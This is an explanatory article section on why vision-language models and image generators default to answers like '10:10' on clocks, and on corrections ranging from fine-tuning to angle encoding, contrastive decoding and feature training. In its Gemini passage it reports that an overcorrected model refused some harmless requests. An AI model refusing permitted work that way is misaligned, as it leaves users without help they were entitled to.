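The number and variety of training pictures may explain why these results seem to conflict with those for TickTockVQA, where fine-tuning on synthetic clocks raised Qwen's accuracy on real pictures. The TickTockVQA experiment probably used a million clocks, whereas this one used only 100 pictures of each design. Twelve thousand synthetic clocks had also failed to improve Qwen's accuracy.

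Reinforcement learning reduced the share of "10:10" answers on photographed clocks from 23.7% to 3.4%. It also weakened the model's preference for multiples of ten on other instruments. Accuracy across all instruments rose from 14.6% to 19.7%, but the largest gains were on simpler ones, such as tachometers and digital displays. The model gave 24 fewer "10:10" answers on the 118 clocks. If its accuracy on clocks rose by the same 5 points, it read only about 6 more of them correctly, so most of those 24 answers changed from one wrong time to another.

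The training had little effect on the model's other abilities. Its score on a test of college-level questions rose from 52.4% to 54.3%, and its score on reading text in pictures fell from 84.7% to 84.2%.

### Distorted dials and altered hands

A model can pass a test on new clocks that look like its training clocks and still fail on others. Fu, González and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*. They made a set of synthetic clocks covering every possible time and fine-tuned a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on some of them. The model had consistently misread these clocks before fine-tuning, but afterwards it read most of 150 new ones about right.

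The newer GPT-4.1 could already read these clocks fairly well without extra training, so the researchers tested it on harder ones, some with dials distorted in the style of Salvador Dalí and others with thinner hands that ended in arrowheads. They measured its average error on 150 clocks of each kind, fine-tuned it on 300 other pictures of each kind, and measured the error again.

| Clocks | Average error before fine-tuning | Average error after fine-tuning | Reduction |
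|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes | 85% |
| Distorted dial | 23 minutes | 13 minutes | 43% |
| Thinner hands with arrowheads | 62 minutes | 48 minutes | 22% |

Fine-tuning helped most on the clocks that GPT-4.1 already read well. The model had more trouble with altered hands than with distorted dials, although people would probably find the distorted dials stranger.

The main reason was that the model mixed up the hands on 45 of the 150 clocks with altered hands, and those 45 accounted for about four-fifths of the total error. It never mixed them up on ordinary clocks. Fu and colleagues think it had learned to tell the hands apart by thickness, a shortcut that would have stopped working when the researchers made the hands thinner. The model could still detect where an altered hand pointed. On dials with only an hour hand, its average error was 6.5 degrees for the normal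 hand and 8.1 degrees for the altered one.

Mistaking one hand for another caused a small share of the errors on TickTockVQA, where models often failed to locate the hands. GPT-4.1 located the hands well on these plain synthetic dials, so mixing them up was its largest remaining source of error. The correction worth making therefore depends on what a model already does well.

### Giving an image generator the angles

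Image generators have to draw a clock showing a requested time, and fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 on captioned clocks did not solve this problem. Güzelant and colleagues therefore gave the generator the angles of the two hands instead of a phrase such as "2:35".

An angle is awkward to represent as a single number, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same direction but far apart as numbers. The researchers represent each angle $\theta$ by the pair

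$$\phi(\theta) = (\sin\theta,\ \cos\theta)$$

which gives about (−0.02, 1.00) for 359 degrees and (0.02, 1.00) for 1 degree. A small network turns the pairs for both hands into two vectors of the kind that normally represent words. The software puts one vector before "hour hand" in the prompt and the other before "minute hand", and the text encoder processes them along with the ordinary words. The encoder itself stays unchanged. Training adjusts only the small network and a set of parameters added to the part of the generator that removes noise.

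The generator also has to learn which part of the picture each vector should affect. The researchers restricted each vector's influence to a box around its own hand in 55% of the training examples, used a box around the whole clock in 30%, and set no restriction in the remaining 15%. From this mixture, the generator learned to place the hands without boxes, which users could supply only if they already knew where the hands should go.

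When GPT-5.6 read the dials, the full method put both hands within 6 degrees of the requested positions in 71.8% of pictures. This fell to 0.2% when the researchers replaced the sine and cosine with the plain angle, to 42.9% when they sorted the angles into fixed bins, and to 20.3% when they removed the mixture of restrictions. They also trained the generator to prefer the correct assignment of the two vectors to the swapped one, much as Swap-DPO does for reading. This added 5 to 12 points, depending on which model read the clocks.

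The method worked as well on unfamiliar clock styles as on familiar ones. Eight of the 20 styles in the test had not appeared in training, including a green marble clock in a hotel and a transparent acrylic one. Accuracy was 71.6% on the unfamiliar styles and 71.9% on the familiar ones when measured with GPT-5.6, 62.8% and 63.4% with Claude Opus 5, and 79.4% and 76.6% with Yang's clock reader. Three people who read the clocks in a sample from both groups found 75.3% correct.

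The results are harder to interpret for 48 less common times, whose minutes were not multiples of five. Yang's reader still counted 77.6% of these pictures as correct, but GPT-5.6 counted only 50.7% and Claude Opus 5 46.7%. The two language models may have rounded their readings. Reading 4:22 as 4:20 puts the minute hand 12 degrees out, which is enough to count a correct picture as wrong. People did not check these pictures.

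This correction has several drawbacks. Someone has to supply the angles, because the generator still can't work them out from a written time. The researchers also had to train separate versions for clocks and for fractions of round objects such as pizzas. When they repeated the clock version's training from different random starting points, its accuracy averaged 72.4% as measured by Yang's reader, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points. The resulting versions differed especially in how often they swapped the hands, so a developer might have to train several and choose the best.

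When the researchers requested a whole pizza, the fraction version sometimes drew a thin slice. This was the one request that ordinary generators handled well, because they draw whole pizzas too readily. The fraction version marks a slice by the angles at which it starts and ends, and a full turn ends at the same angle as no turn. Adding the fraction as a plain number restored whole pizzas in the examples shown, but made very small slices much too large.

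For a single picture, attaching a drawing of the dial is simpler and requires no training.

### Corrections at the time of use

Users and developers can also change how they use a finished model. In tests by Lin and colleagues, detailed instructions and extra reasoning barely improved how well models read instruments. For jokes and stories, verbalized sampling can restore some variety.

Cropping removes surroundings that might trigger a default answer and enlarges what remains. The best evidence that it helps comes from tests by Vo and colleagues on altered objects, not clocks, in which removing the backgrounds more than doubled accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini also did better on questions for which it cropped or enlarged the picture, but it chose when to do so and those questions may have been easier.

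A program can convert the angles of a clock's two hands into a time without error, but it has to find the hands first. Yang and colleagues tested an older program that looks for edges and straight lines, using the same cropped clocks they gave their own system. The older program read 7.7% to 9.7% of the clocks correctly, while their system read 77% to 80%. Lin and colleagues tested two specialised gauge-reading programs, which read 11.9% and 4.2% of real dials correctly, compared with about 31% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A current model that writes its own code and checks the result against the picture might do better than these programs.

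Contrastive decoding changes the model's probabilities before the software selects an answer. Leng and colleagues proposed a version for vision-language models in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023). The software runs the model once with the picture $v$ and once with a noisy copy $v'$, then favours answers that the clear picture made more likely:

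$$q_\alpha(y) \propto \frac{q(y \mid v)^{1+\alpha}}{q(y \mid v')^{\alpha}}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. If the copy is too noisy to contain any information, $q(y \mid v')$ is simply the prior $P(y)$. By Bayes' rule, $q(y \mid v)$ is proportional to $P(y)\,P(v \mid y)$, so the formula becomes

$$q_\alpha(y) \propto P(y)\,P(v \mid y)^{1+\alpha}$$

This has the same form as guidance in an image generator. It leaves the prior unchanged and strengthens the evidence from the picture. In the earlier example, the prior favoured 10:10 over 2:35 by 719 to 1 and the picture favoured 2:35 by 100 to 1, so 10:10 won. With $\alpha = 1$, the evidence counts as 10,000 to 1, and 2:35 wins by about 14 to 1. If the model has extracted nothing from the picture, the odds stay at 719 to 1 in favour of 10:10.

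Counting the evidence more than once can also produce new errors. In the blurred photograph of a dog, the evidence favoured three legs by 18 to 1 and the prior favoured four by 499 to 1, so four was the better answer by about 28 to 1. With $\alpha = 2$, the evidence counts as $18^3$, or 5,832 to 1, which outweighs the prior, and the model would answer three.

Leng and colleagues reported that their method, contrastive decoding, made models less likely to mention objects that were not in the picture. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025), Yin and colleagues argued that such gains came mostly from shifting the balance of yes and no answers in a way that suited the test, and from making the choice of words less random. The tests concerned whether an object was present, which is easier to see than the exact angle of a clock hand. Contrastive decoding also roughly doubles the computing needed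 for each answer, because the model processes two versions of the picture.

### Errors on ordinary cases

A correction can reduce a model's overall accuracy if it makes the model even slightly less accurate on common cases. Suppose one dog in 500 has an unusual number of legs. A correction raises the model's accuracy on those dogs from 2% to 60%, but lowers its accuracy on ordinary dogs from 100% to 99%. In 50,000 pictures, it fixes 58 errors and introduces 499. This might be worthwhile for someone searching for injured dogs, but the model would be worse for most users.

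The same applies to clocks. A program that always answered "10:10" would be right for 97% of the watches on Amazon's bestseller list. Llama, after all its training, correctly read only 28% of the wristwatches in TickTockVQA. Those pictures are harder to read than sharp product photographs, so Llama would do better on Amazon's list, but it would have to improve enormously to match the fixed answer there.

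Developers therefore need to test a corrected model on the cases that its old default got right. The clock studies mostly left these out. Lin and colleagues avoided photographs of clocks at 10:10, so their test can't show whether the retrained model still recognises that time. Güzelant and colleagues tested only quarter-hours and minutes that are not multiples of five, so they left out 10:10 too. Their training data contained fewer than half as many clocks near 10:10 as near other times, on average, so their model may have become worse at reading times near 10:10.

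Google's Gemini overcorrected in a well-known case in February 2024. Image generators had often drawn people in many roles as white, so Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. Users found that it did this even when asked for a particular historical group, drawing Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Second World War. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people while it worked on the problem. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google's Prabhakar Raghavan explained that the tuning had failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

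Varied pictures are a reasonable correction when a user asks for "a doctor", because the request leaves the person's appearance open, but a request for a German soldier in 1943 leaves much less open. Similarly, a generator that has learned to vary the time on its clocks should do so when the prompt gives no time, but not when the user asks for 10:10 or for a watch advertisement.

### Why the cause often remains

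Most of these corrections change how a model handles one kind of input. The original training data and the way the model learned from them stay the same, so other defaults survive. For example, training a model on clocks set to every time of day doesn't teach it to count a dog's legs instead of assuming it has four. Fu and colleagues argue that even for clocks alone, developers would need new data for every variation that the model fails on, such as distorted dials and unusual hands.

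Suppressing an answer leaves even more of the cause in place. OpenAI told Codex not to mention goblins, which changed the text users saw but not the model that had learned the habit. Similarly, blocking the answer "10:10" would force a clock-reading model to give another time without helping it make out the hands. A new habit can also replace the old one. GPT-4o mini used "delves" less than ChatGPT-3.5 did, but it used "underscore" far more.

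A deeper correction would change the internal features a model uses to represent pictures. Hu and colleagues found that these features grouped clock pictures partly by appearance instead of by the time shown. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B to give pictures of the same time similar features, even when the lighting or camera angle differed. They also trained it to give pictures of different times more distinct features the further apart the times were.

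After this stage, the picture whose features best matched those of a given picture showed the same time in 90% of cases, up from 77%. A score for how clearly the features grouped by time rose from 0.07 to 0.34, out of a maximum of 1. Two further stages taught the model to locate the pointer before giving a reading and gave higher rewards for answers closer to the true value. The trained models lost accuracy more slowly as the camera tilted or the lighting worsened. This correction works for gauges as well as clocks, but it depends on synthetic pictures for which a program can supply the exact reading. Developers would need a different measure of similarity for legs, logos or wine glasses.
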